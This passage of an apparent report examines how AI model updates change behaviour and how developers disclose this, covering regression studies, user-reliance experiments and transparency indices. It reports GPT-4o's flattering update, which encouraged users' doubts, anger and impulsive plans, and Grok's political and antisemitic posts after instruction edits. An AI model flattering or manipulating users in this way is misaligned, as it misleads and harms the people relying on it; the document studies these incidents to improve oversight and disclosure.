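Language models have the same problem. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared successive versions of small open models. They report the negative flip rate, which is the share of the old version's right answers that the new version gets wrong, or one minus compatibility. Qwen3 was more accurate than Qwen2.5 on average, but it chose the howler monkey as the loudest animal on Earth, where Qwen2.5 had correctly named the blue whale. In another question, a teacher gives five classes every weekday and eight on Saturday, and Qwen3's answer is what you would get by counting only one weekday in the week.

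*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) measured how much of the change between model versions is due to chance. Each model answered 2,000 questions ten times, and a question counted as changed only if the difference was too large to be explained by random variation between runs. From Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, accuracy rose by 1.6 points, but 11.0% of the questions improved and 10.3% got worse. From Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, accuracy rose by 2.8 points, with 15.3% better and 12.7% worse. Llama got worse at physics and Qwen at law, so a lawyer who switched to Qwen3 because of its higher overall score would have ended up with a model that was worse at legal questions.

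These figures call for caution, partly because a question that a model always got right can only get worse, which explains some of the decline. When Cacioli shuffled the version labels at random, as many Qwen questions could appear to get worse as with the real labels. Counting flips from single runs is even less reliable. For the Llama models, single runs flagged 329 questions as changed, but 83 of those hadn't reliably changed, and they missed 179 of the 425 that had. Cacioli recommends publishing the share of reliably changed questions alongside every new accuracy figure.

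The prompt affects compatibility too. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) used language models to judge how well documents answered a search query. With one prompt, moving from Llama 3 to 3.1 lost 6.7% of the older model's correct judgements, a compatibility of about 0.93. A second prompt caused much higher losses for nearly all model families in the study.

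Developers can reduce negative flips, the questions a model answered correctly before an update and gets wrong after it. *MUSCLE* (2024) describes a small add-on trained to help an updated model keep more of its predecessor's right answers, and Cacioli reports that it cut negative flips by up to 40%. Sheng and Lu tried sending the riskiest tenth of questions back to the old version. In one test this caught 29% of the flips and raised accuracy by 1.8 points, but in others it lost about as many right answers as it gained.

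None of these experiments tested people working with the language model, as Bansal and colleagues did with Marvin. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) argues that the danger is greatest for people who already know a system well and trust it. Users can't see how an update has changed the system's reasoning, a problem the paper calls "update opacity", so they take longer to correct their understanding of the system.

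### What companies told their users

#### OpenAI's flattering update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began giving ChatGPT users a new version of GPT-4o, the default model at the time. The new version flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why testing didn't stop the release. Some expert testers had said the model "felt" slightly off. But OpenAI's launch tests didn't measure flattery and generally produced good results, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. By Sunday 27 April the company could see the problem. It edited the model's hidden instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday.

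OpenAI hadn't announced the update, because it expected the effect to be subtle. It admits that its release notes didn't contain enough information. Its first statement on the rollback, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared late on 29 April, according to VentureBeat (2025). In a fuller account on 2 May, OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations.

In August 2025 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, then brought it back after users objected. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the protest. About 13% mentioned practical dependence, such as work routines built around the model, and one user called losing it without notice "a huge blow to business". OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice before it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, according to *The User Side of AI Model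 Lifecycles* (2026). This was an improvement, but two weeks is still short notice for a firm in the middle of a long project such as designing a school.

#### Grok's hidden instructions

Grok, xAI's chatbot, answers questions in public on the social network X. On 14 May 2025 it started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. xAI said the next day that someone had edited Grok's hidden instructions without authorisation, directing it to give a particular answer on a political topic. The company promised to publish the instructions on the code-sharing site GitHub, prevent employees from editing them without review, and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

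In July Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. xAI apologised a few days later and blamed an update to code upstream of the chatbot. The update had been live for 16 hours. So publishing the instructions did not prevent another failure within two months.

#### Anthropic's server bugs and Claude Code

Three bugs in the systems that run Claude lowered the quality of some answers in August and early September 2025. The longest affected Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September. Anthropic gave these dates in a notice that Willison (2025) quoted on 9 September, and said the bug had affected "a small percentage" of requests. In the worst hour, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were affected, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). On 12 September Anthropic added another model to its list of affected models, and by 17 September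 it had published a technical account, according to its incident page, *Model output quality* (2025). In that account, which Willison also quotes, Anthropic says it never reduces quality because of demand, the time of day or server load.

Users complained again in spring 2026, this time about Claude Code. Anthropic eventually traced the complaints to three changes in the product. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that neither the model's weights nor the service developers use to build their own products had changed.

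On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because some users were waiting too long for answers. Its tests had shown only slightly worse results on most tasks, but users found the product less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April, according to The Decoder. On 26 March it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning after a user returned to an idle session. This made Claude seem "forgetful and repetitive", according to the company's report (quoted in Willison, 2026). On 16 April it added a hidden instruction to write less, which made the code worse, and removed it four days later.

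Anthropic says it began investigating in early March but at first couldn't reproduce the problems in its own use or tests. Fortune (2026) reports that by 14 April, the head of Claude Code had responded to the complaints by explaining the lower default effort setting. Claude Code users could raise the effort, but Pro subscribers using the desktop app or Cowork, another Anthropic product, couldn't. In late April, Anthropic published the full report and reset subscribers' usage limits.

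| Problem | Began | Company's public explanation | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's edited instructions | 14 May 2025 | 15 May 2025 | 1 day |
| GPT-4o's flattery | 24 April 2025 | 29 April 2025 | 5 days |
| Claude Code's deleted reasoning | 26 March 2026 | Late April 2026 | About 4 weeks |
| Longest Claude server bug | 5 August 2025 | By 9 September 2025 | About 5 weeks |

The companies were quickest to explain the failures that anyone could see. A chatbot that brings up South African politics under an unrelated post is obviously malfunctioning. Users can mistake slightly worse code for bad luck, and a slightly weaker bracket would be even harder to notice.

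### Pinning, change logs, prompts and notices

Version pinning lets deployers keep using one dated version of a model until they decide to switch. This would protect the engineer from the flips that come with a new model and give the company time to repeat its tests. But pinning keeps only the model the same, so it wouldn't have helped with the Claude server bugs. *SafeLLM4SE* warns that changes to the systems that run a model can change its behaviour under the same model name. A pinned version also keeps its faults, and it stops working when the developer retires it.

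A change log is a dated list of what the company changed. Unlike pinning, it helps even with accidental changes, because the company can add the dates of a bug after finding it. An engineer who used the affected model on 20 August can then recheck that day's work, provided she recorded which drawings the assistant helped with.

When a company publishes its model's hidden instructions, outsiders can spot an edit and compare the old wording with the new. They still can't see a change to the weights or the reasoning effort, and publishing helps only if the published text matches the text in use. Readers may also struggle to predict what an edit will do. Anthropic's staff didn't foresee that asking Claude to write less would make its code worse.

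A notice in the product is the best way to handle a new default, at least when users can change the setting back. Someone who knew on 4 March that Claude Code's default had changed to medium effort could have switched back to high effort the same day.

How much notices change what people do is less certain. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research in which users often kept trusting a system after an update had made it worse. It also cites a study in which simply telling people that the model had been updated helped to repair their trust after failures. That isn't necessarily good news, since the new version may not deserve the trust. A notice should therefore say what got worse as well as what got better. For the engineer's assistant, an entry in the change log might read:

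> **Version 2.4, 1 December 2026.** On our standard test of 1,000 joints, correct answers rose from 960 to 968. The new version corrected 30 wrong answers but got 22 joints wrong that version 2.3 had right, so its compatibility with version 2.3 is 0.98. Of the 22 new failures, 19 involve steel splice plates, where the assistant now tends to choose too few bolts. The temperature, reasoning effort and hidden instructions have not changed. You can keep using version 2.3 until 1 June 2027.

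Most companies would announce this update as a small improvement in accuracy. An engineer who reads about the splice plates knows which steel joints to start checking. If she is halfway through designing the school, she can finish it on version 2.3. She still has to trust the company to supply the version it names, unless someone outside the company tests whether the model has changed.

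## Whether disclosure helps the people who use the system

A note about splice plates helps the engineer only if she checks those joints and her own calculation is better than the assistant's. Researchers have tested several kinds of disclosure on users, who often respond to what they read without making better decisions.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance means following the system when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Researchers can express both as rates:

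- over-reliance = wrong answers followed / all wrong answers
- under-reliance = right answers rejected / all right answers

Suppose a trainee at the engineer's firm uses an assistant on 100 joints, and it gets 80 of them right. For each joint, he either accepts its answer or calculates by hand, which he gets right half the time. The company then tells him what kinds of joint the assistant tends to get wrong, and he does another 100 joints of the same difficulty.

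| | Before disclosure | After disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers he follows, out of 80 | 70 | 64 |
| Wrong answers he follows, out of 20 | 12 | 5 |
| Over-reliance | 60% | 25% |
| Under-reliance | 12.5% | 20% |
| Joints he does by hand | 18 | 31 |
| Finished joints that are right | 79 | 79.5 |

The last row adds the right answers he followed to half of the joints he did by hand: 70 + 9 = 79 before, and 64 + 15.5 = 79.5 after. He now accepts far fewer wrong answers, but he also recalculates 16 joints that the assistant had right and gets eight of them wrong. He does 13 more calculations for an average gain of half a joint. He would have scored 80 if he had accepted every answer. *AutoAnalysis* found the same lack of synergy in real experiments.

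The result depends heavily on how often he is right without the assistant. If an experienced engineer followed and rejected the same answers but got 90% of her own calculations right, her score would rise from 86.2 to 91.9. The same change in behaviour would lower the score of anyone who is right less than about 46% of the time by hand.

Trust also has to be measured separately from reliance and results. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), which examines real conversations with language models, distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a choice. The trainee might distrust the assistant and still accept its answers because he is in a hurry. A questionnaire can measure his trust, but measuring his reliance requires recording which answers he accepts, and measuring results requires checking the finished joints.

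### Accuracy figures and expectations

Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, tested whether a stated accuracy changes how often people follow a model. Their 1,994 participants read about real speed dates and predicted whether one person would want to see the other again. They then saw a model's prediction and could change their own. Some read that the model had been right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time in earlier tests, and others got no figure. All of them saw the same 40 dates with the same predictions. (The figures were true. The researchers had built four models with these accuracies, and all four made the same predictions for these dates.)

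People followed the model's predictions more often when its stated accuracy was 90% or 95% than when it was lower or missing. After 20 dates, they learned that the model had been right 80% of the time. Stated accuracy then mattered much less, explaining 1.4% of the variation in how often people switched to the model's answer, down from about 6% before this feedback. Paying people ten cents for each correct prediction made no detectable difference.

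A second experiment divided 757 people into two groups. In one group, the model was right about all of the first 20 dates, and the stated figure still affected how often people followed it afterwards. In the other, the model was right about only 55% of them. Once people in that group learned this, those who had read "90%" no longer followed the model detectably more often than those who had read "60%". But in a third experiment, with 1,042 people, those who had read "90%" still relied on the model more than those who had read "50%", even after the same poor performance. A large enough difference in the published figure can apparently still affect how much people rely on a model after some bad experience with it.

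These experiments show that people respond to accuracy figures, not that they use them well. The predictions were identical, so someone who read "95%" had no better reason to follow them than someone who read "60%". A developer that tests its assistant on easy joints and truthfully publishes the high score could therefore lead users to rely on the assistant more than they should.

Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019), in *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, studied people's expectations of an assistant that highlighted meeting requests in emails. They set its accuracy at 50% because people expected about 75%. Before using it, some participants saw a gauge showing 50%, some saw example sentences and whether the assistant flagged each one, and some got a slider that controlled how readily it flagged a sentence. In a first study, with 116 people after exclusions, those who saw the gauge expected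 an accuracy 11.5 percentage points lower than those who didn't, but still higher than the 50% it showed.

In the second study, 325 people (after exclusions) used the assistant to handle 20 emails. One version missed eight meeting requests and raised two false alarms, while the other missed two and raised eight. Each version was right about ten emails, but people judged the one with more false alarms to be about 13 points more accurate. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that this is because ignoring a mistaken highlight takes less effort than scheduling a missed meeting by hand. A single accuracy figure would have been the same for both versions, so it would not have shown the difference that users cared about most.

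Among people who used the version with many misses, those who had seen the gauge, the examples or the slider were more willing to accept the assistant, averaging 5.23 on a seven-point scale against 4.56 for those who had not. The other version, which had disappointed people less, showed no such effect. The preparation made no significant difference to how accurately people handled the emails, which a company would miss if it measured only satisfaction.

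#### Learning from experience with a chatbot

Both 2019 papers used simple prediction software. A chatbot can also argue for its answer. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn how reliable a chatbot is. Participants answered 30 questions about subjects such as physics and probability, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with an assistant, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. They didn't know that the researchers had instructed the assistant to argue for a particular answer. In the earlier conversations, the assistant had always been right for some participants and always wrong for others.

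When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the reliable assistant 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, they followed the reliable one 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48%. So people told the two apart only when they were given the correct answers. Reliance usually started high and fell when people saw mistakes, instead of building up as the assistant got answers right.

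An assistant that is always wrong is unrealistic, and the questions were difficult. In a trial run, students got only 47% of them right, slightly worse than tossing a coin, so they could hardly have caught the assistant's mistakes themselves. An engineer would notice some bad brackets, but she may wait decades for feedback on the others, because a weak bracket can hold until the first serious earthquake. The developer's test results could stand in for that feedback, although Jones and colleagues didn't test whether a written figure works as well as seeing the answers.

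People in the speed-dating experiments did adjust to the model's real performance, but Yin and colleagues also gave them a score halfway through. Neither experiment suggests that people can work out a system's accuracy just by using it.

### Warnings about limitations

Most chat products carry a line such as "AI can make mistakes". *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared this line with more detailed warnings in an experiment with 500 American adults. One group of 116 saw only the standard line, at the bottom of a simulated chatbot. The other 384 first went through a series of cards, each of which named a risk, gave an example of a bad answer to a health question and said why it was bad. Some people got cards about general risks of language models, and some got cards about health risks. Half of the card designs also explained the causes, for example that a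 model generates text from probabilities.

Everyone then read the same five conversations about health, with answers ChatGPT had written in January 2026. Trust averaged 3.13 out of 5 among people who saw only the standard line and 2.73 among those who saw cards, a medium-sized effect. Health cards lowered trust more than general ones. Explaining the causes had no statistically significant effect, which gives some reason to doubt that users need to know how models work.

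The cards didn't make people more confident about deciding when to use a language model. Average confidence was 3.97 with the standard line and 3.85 with the cards, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But seeing the cards was associated with higher confidence among people who knew more about AI and lower confidence among people who like analytical thinking less.

How much this matters is hard to judge, because confidence can be misplaced. Among participants who saw only the standard line, those who understood language models least were the most trusting and confident, so for them a fall in confidence might have been an improvement. The experiment also couldn't measure reliance in the sense used above, since nobody had to accept or reject an answer. Participants did say how comfortable they would be using a language model or a search engine for five kinds of task. The cards shifted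 preferences away from language models for medical questions and for help with living with a condition. They had no detectable effect on preferences for emotional companionship, where people favored the language model throughout.

Lowering people's trust in a system doesn't necessarily help them judge which answers to trust. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a test of three interventions meant to help people rely on language models appropriately, which means following right answers and rejecting wrong ones. Each intervention reduced over-reliance in at least some versions of the experiment, but they generally failed to improve appropriate reliance. Some participants became more confident after bad decisions. The trainee's results show how over-reliance can fall without appropriate reliance improving. Anything that makes people reject more answers will reduce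 over-reliance, including a warning that gives no hint about which answers are wrong.

Zhou and colleagues found that warnings reduced trust, whereas Kocielnik and colleagues found that they made people more accepting. The timing probably explains much of the difference. Kocielnik's participants gave their final ratings after the assistant had disappointed them, though less so for those who had expected less. Zhou's participants read finished conversations that contained no signs of risk, so they learned about the risks mainly from the cards.

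### Training data

There is less evidence on disclosing training data, and it is more discouraging. Yin and colleagues describe an experiment by Kennedy and co-authors about software that predicts whether criminals will reoffend. Participants chose between pairs of invented models that differed in stated accuracy, the size of the training dataset, who had made the model, and several other features. They generally paid most attention to the size of the dataset, the maker and the accuracy, and less often considered how relevant the training data was.

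This would be a problem for an engineer using the structural assistant, because "3% timber" should affect her behaviour more than "one million documents". The result may not apply to her, however, since choosing between descriptions of imaginary models is very different from using one at work, and an engineer has a better idea of what relevant data would look like than a member of the public judging software for courts. A company could also reduce the problem by putting the share of timber first and leaving the total to the longer document.

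A better solution may be to state the consequence along with the fact. For example, documentation for a Microsoft model that picks out the key sentences of a text explained that the model was trained on documents such as news articles, so it might be less accurate on conversations and transcripts. Readers can then see when to be careful without knowing how training works.

### Expressed uncertainty

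A system can also disclose doubt about a particular answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people estimated how likely a model's answers were to be right. Each person judged 40 answers to either multiple-choice or trivia questions. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, which are now well out of date.

The researchers also extracted the probability that the model assigned to each answer, which users don't normally see. Given one right answer and one wrong answer picked at random, the model assigned the higher probability to the right one about 75% to 78% of the time. People who read the model's ordinary explanations ranked such pairs correctly only about 59% or 60% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. So the models' probabilities contained useful information about their errors that the explanations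 didn't convey to readers.

Next, the researchers had the models begin their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People's estimates were higher when the wording was more confident. They were also higher when the explanation was longer, although longer explanations didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. An assistant that writes three paragraphs about a bracket may therefore seem more reliable than one that writes a sentence, even if both have chosen the same bracket.

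Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal probability. In these cases, people's confidence was closer to the model's real accuracy, and they were better at spotting wrong answers. But on the multiple-choice questions, where people also had to give their own answers, those answers were no more accurate.

This is because participants, like the trainee, mostly lacked expertise in the subjects. They agreed with the model in 82% of cases. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time. Knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't help people much if they can't find a better one. The engineer has the timber code and can do the calculation, so she should benefit more, but this experiment can't show by how much.

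Other research has generally also found that people rely less on language models that convey uncertainty. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) cites several such studies. Explanations seem to increase reliance. In a large experiment that *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* summarises, explanations alone made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers.

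In the same experiment, source citations were associated with less over-reliance, but *Signals, Evidence, and Context* cites work in which citations increased trust even when they gave the answer little support. Both findings might be right if some people open the sources and others are reassured by seeing a link. A reference to the timber code beside a bracket would then help an engineer who looks up the clause but mislead one who doesn't.

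### Settings

The slider in the email experiment is a rare test of giving users control over a setting. In the first study, 87% of the people who had it moved it, and they felt more in control than those who didn't. In the second study, acceptance of the version with many misses fell by 0.81 points during use among people who had no preparation, but by only 0.17 among those who had the slider.

However, the researchers had randomly assigned each person a version of the assistant whose pattern of errors was fixed in advance, so the slider apparently didn't change what the assistant highlighted. If so, people became more tolerant because they felt in control. This is a good reason to be suspicious when a company adds controls to a product and reports that users like them. A temperature slider on the structural assistant might please the engineer just as much without helping her choose a bracket.

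Two findings also give some indirect evidence about showing people that results vary. *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025) describes research in which conflicting AI outputs improved users' comprehension but lowered their opinion of the AI's ability. In the experiment on explanations and sources, people over-relied less when a wrong explanation contained inconsistencies. Both results suggest that the assistant could disclose its sensitivity by running the engineer's question in two wordings and showing her both brackets if they differ. She would then see the problem in her own case, without interpreting a statistic.

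That is still quite different from the disclosures about settings that a company might publish, such as the temperature, the reasoning effort, or a statement that rewording the question affects the answer for one difficult joint in seven. An experiment on these would need to give engineers such a statement and record whether they asked again in different words. It would also need to check whether the brackets they finally chose were right, because asking again takes time and could replace one wrong answer with another.

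### What professionals ask for

People who build products also read disclosures, and they want different things from them. In *Designerly Understanding*, Liao, Subramonyam and colleagues (2023) interviewed 23 practitioners, mostly designers, and recruited 17 of the 23 through one large technology company. Each practitioner spent up to 25 minutes designing a feature for a social network whose users shared articles without understanding them. They had to use the Microsoft model that extracts key sentences, and received its documentation and 20 examples of its output.

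The documentation affected participants' designs. One participant applied the model only to longer articles, and another decided to use it for factual articles but not for opinion pieces. After reading a list of possible harms, several thought of new ones specific to their design. One worried that if the model summarised tidy articles best, the feature might favour clickbait.

Yet only five of the 23 said they understood the model well. Participants asked for information about the training data, separate results for different kinds of article, and the model's confidence in each output. They also asked whether they could adapt the model. Radiologists in the study mentioned earlier also asked about training data and known difficulties, so such requests don't come only from designers.

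People's sense of how well they understood the model was a poor guide to how well informed they were. Of the six people with the least experience of designing with AI, five skipped the step of looking through several examples, yet three felt that they understood the model well. Of the other 17, two skipped that step and two felt that they understood the model well. The groups are tiny, and Liao and colleagues warn against generalising from them, but the results are still a reason not to evaluate a model card by asking readers whether they found it clear.

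Most of the difficulty came from applying general information to a particular product. No developer can anticipate every use, so Liao and colleagues recommend letting readers test the model with their own examples. They add that readers need help choosing examples, because people who pick a few convenient ones can get a false impression.

For the structural assistant, the developer could provide a test page where a firm enters joints it has already calculated by hand. A firm that builds in timber would learn more from 30 of its own joints than from an average over 1,000 joints that are mostly steel. The firm would have to include some awkward joints, such as timber beams on steel plates, or it might conclude that the assistant is safer than it is.

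### A document, an introduction or a notice

A company can put the same fact in a document, in an introduction before first use, or in a notice beside the answer. Documents suit people who are choosing or building a product and have time to compare details, but even they can struggle with them. Some of Liao's participants found model documentation hard to digest, partly because it explained complicated things in plain blocks of text, and preferred talking to the data scientists who had built the model.

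Kocielnik's participants spent an average of only 15 seconds on their introduction, but it still changed how they felt about the assistant. Zhou's participants had to do more. Each card stayed on the screen for at least five seconds, and they had to say how important the risk was and whether they had already known about it. Since the comparison group saw only a line at the bottom of the screen, the experiment can't separate the effect of the cards' content from the effect of making people read it. A company that copied the cards' text into its help pages may not get the same result.

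A notice shown while someone is using a system can address the task at hand, but it also interrupts. Rezwana and Ford (2025), in *Improving User Experience with FAICO*, reviewed 107 papers on how AI systems should communicate with people during creative work. In several studies, unprompted messages annoyed people, particularly when they broke someone's concentration, though they could also increase trust and encourage people to be more critical of the output. Experienced users often preferred to get messages when they weren't working. They suggest giving experts more detail and beginners less, to avoid overwhelming beginners. Much of this research concerns what people enjoy or prefer, which may not be what prevents mistakes.

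The most effective notices may be the least welcome. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* cites research on cognitive forcing, which means designing a product so that people must think before they accept an answer. This can curb over-reliance, but it takes users more effort. The structural assistant could, for example, ask the engineer for her own rough estimate before it displays a bracket. She would soon resent this for routine steel joints, but might accept it for timber, where the assistant is often wrong.

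Some notices can do harm. Zhou and colleagues cite research in which certification labels raised people's trust in a system before they used it and made them less vigilant. An "independently tested" badge beside every bracket could have this effect even if the tests covered only steel.

It is probably best to give the engineer and her firm each piece of information when they can use it. Her firm would get the full document before buying the assistant. She would learn before her first project that nobody has tested the assistant on earthquake loads, because that affects how she plans the work. The warning about timber would appear only when she enters a timber joint.

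No experiment described here lasted long enough to show whether she would still read that warning after six months. The email study took about ten minutes on average and the health study 24. She might start clicking through the warning, as people did with the cookie notices that Friedman and colleagues studied. To test this, researchers would have to compare how often engineers recalculate the tenth timber joint and the two-hundredth.

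## Scoring disclosures for completeness and clarity

Testing a disclosure on working engineers would take months. It is much quicker to score the document itself on whether it contains the right facts and whether a reader could understand them. The score can show what a developer left out, but not whether the engineers' drawings got safer.

### How the Foundation Model Transparency Index works

The best-known scoring instrument is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which a team of American university researchers has published three times since October 2023. ("Foundation model" means much the same as "general-purpose model".) The 2025 edition has 100 indicators, each a question about what a company has made public. Thirty-four concern the resources used to build the model, such as data and computing power, 30 concern the model itself, and 36 concern its use after release.

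The researchers also have to decide what counts as an answer. In the first two editions, a company could earn a point for describing its model's capabilities in very broad terms. Wan gives "text generation" as an example of a description that is too broad to be useful. The 2025 edition instead requires a list of the capabilities the developer specifically worked on during post-training. The team wrote a sample answer for every indicator so companies could see what would earn the point.

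The team asked 23 developers to answer all 100 questions about their flagship models. Seven did, and ten others, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, didn't take part. One company said its staff were too busy, and another said it didn't see itself as an AI developer. For the remaining six, including Anthropic and xAI, the researchers searched the companies' own publications and wrote the reports themselves. They also had an AI agent run the same search. On average, the agent found information the researchers had missed on 13 indicators per company and overlooked information on eight, so even experts can easily miss a published fact they are looking for.

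Two researchers then independently scored each answer as 1 or 0. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion. Companies saw their draft scores and could correct or add to the answers, which raised the average score by almost ten points and AI21 Labs' score by 19. The final score is the number of points, so every indicator counts equally.

### Twenty questions about data

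Twenty indicators cover training data. Twelve are about how the developer obtained the data, and three are about how the developer processed it. The other five cover the data's size, its mix of languages, its mix of subjects, whether any outsider has access to it, and whether an outsider could reassemble it.

The first indicator covers methods of acquiring data. In its *IBM Transparency Report*, Stanford CRFM, the university centre that houses the index, gives IBM the point for naming four methods: existing public datasets, web crawling, licensing and synthetic data. Its *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives OpenAI a zero for a general sentence about public information, partners, users and human trainers.

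IBM earned all 20 points for data, though five were for things it said it doesn't do. For example, it said it doesn't train on customers' prompts, so it had no customer notice to describe. Giving points for such answers is reasonable because customers may well want to know that a company doesn't do these things.

Even IBM's answers wouldn't help the engineer much. IBM estimates that 40% of its documents concern finance and business, 7% education and science, and 4% technology, but gives no figure for construction. About 1.5% of the documents that aren't computer code are in Japanese. These percentages describe what IBM collected before it decided how much of each kind to use, so the model may have learned from a different mix.

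Most companies disclosed far less. On average they earned 31% of the points for disclosing how they acquired data and 15% of the points for describing its properties. Eight of the 13 earned no points for properties.

### The 2025 scores

| Company | Score out of 100 | Who wrote the first report |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | Company |
| Writer | 72 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | Company |
| Anthropic | 46 | Index team |
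| Google | 41 | Company |
| Amazon | 39 | Company |
| OpenAI | 35 | Company |
| DeepSeek | 32 | Index team |
| Meta | 31 | Company |
| Alibaba | 26 | Index team |
| Mistral | 18 | Index team |
| Midjourney | 14 | Index team |
| xAI | 14 | Index team |

The average is about 41. (One passage in the paper gives Anthropic 43 and Meta 28, but only scores of 46 and 31 fit the published average.) IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon, which sell their models mainly to other businesses, average 68. Wan suggests that business customers demand more information because they take on some of the model's risks.

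A company can have a high total and still not disclose what a particular reader needs. AI21 Labs came third but scored no points for the properties of its data, while Meta, with less than half AI21's total, stated how much data it used.

### From 37 to 58 to 41

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. Much of this rise and fall comes from changes in method rather than from companies disclosing more and then less.

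*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* used the same 100 indicators as the first edition but a different method of gathering evidence. In 2023 the researchers searched for public information themselves. In 2024 the companies wrote their own reports and could publish new information in them, which they did for 16.6 indicators on average. In 2025 only seven companies wrote their own reports. They scored 54 on average, while the six companies whose reports the team wrote averaged 25.

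The indicators also changed in 2025. Only nine stayed the same, 55 were new, and the team adapted the other 36 from old ones, often making them stricter. A company that repeated its disclosures from the previous year could therefore have lost points.

The list of companies also changed. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI were scored for the first time and averaged 21.5. Scores for the nine companies in both the 2024 and 2025 editions fell by only five or six points on average, not 17. The six companies in every edition score about seven points higher than in 2023.

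Some companies disclose less than they used to. In 2024 OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its provider of computing power, and AI21 Labs said it had trained on 1.2 trillion tokens. In 2025 neither company answered the corresponding question. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025.

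No 2026 edition seems to have appeared yet. (The 2026 version of Wan's paper is the 2025 edition, published in a journal.) The team designed the 2025 data indicators to match the European template, and it expects European law to make companies say more about their data. The next edition may show whether that has happened.

### Limitations, reproducibility and change logs

The earlier editions had separate indicators for limitations, but the 2025 edition combines limitations with risks. A company earns one point for listing the risks it considered and another for publishing test results on most of them. IBM listed seven, including violence, substance abuse and leaks of personal information, and scored between 0.81 and 0.87 on each. All seven concern harmful content a model might write, rather than tasks it does badly. The developer of the structural assistant could therefore earn both points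 with a similar list that doesn't mention timber or earthquakes.

The standard for reproducibility is much higher because a developer has to publish open-source code and prompts that let outsiders repeat its tests. Twelve of the 13 companies published results on their models' capabilities, but only AI21 Labs and IBM made those tests reproducible. Only IBM did so for tests of risk.

All 13 companies earned the point for a change log, which needs only a record of each version's new features, fixes or improvements. One of IBM's entries mentions "improved general performance". Companies don't have to report what got worse, so the assistant's entry about splice plates would earn the same single point. Seven companies met a separate indicator on how they number and retire versions. IBM, for example, gives customers of its own service at least 90 days' notice before retiring a model.

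### Grades for five European documents

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) presents a more detailed instrument, with 242 questions, for assessing the training data summaries that EU law requires. Evaluators rate each answer as sufficient (1), partially sufficient (0.5) or insufficient (0), then multiply the rating by a weight for the question's importance.

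Each question tests one quality of the document. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness make up the transparency score. Accessibility and comprehension make up the usefulness score, which is meant to show whether someone like the illustrator could find the document, understand it and act on it. In January 2026 Blankvoort and colleagues graded the five documents they could find:

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
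|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) |
| Bielik | SpeakLeash | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) |

Apertus's transparency score shows how the arithmetic works. Evaluators average the weighted ratings for each quality within a section, then average the four qualities to get the section's score. Apertus got 87.04% for the document as a whole, 74.62% for general information, and 100% in each of the other six sections. According to the paper, the total is the average of the eight sections:

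(87.04 + 74.62 + 6 × 100) / 8 = 95.2

But the published total is 92.9%, so the calculation must have differed from the description. It may have given more weight to longer sections. General information, where Apertus did worst, contains 54 of the 242 questions.

A gap of two points hardly matters for Apertus, but the same problem affects which of two other summaries looks more useful. SmolLM3's published usefulness score is well above Bielik's, but averaging the section scores as the paper describes gives SmolLM3 69.8% and Bielik 83.5%. SmolLM3's score falls so much because it got 0% for usefulness in the section on synthetic data, apparently after its developers put some information in the wrong field.

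Phi-4's D and F are weak evidence of how Microsoft would fill in the public summary required by law, because Microsoft never presented the graded document as that summary. The file was titled "Data Summary", and Blankvoort and colleagues included it because its structure closely matched the template and a reader could easily mistake it for the legal summary. It is still a poor summary. The section on user data is missing, and the answer to one question about the data is that "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

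### Surveys of model cards

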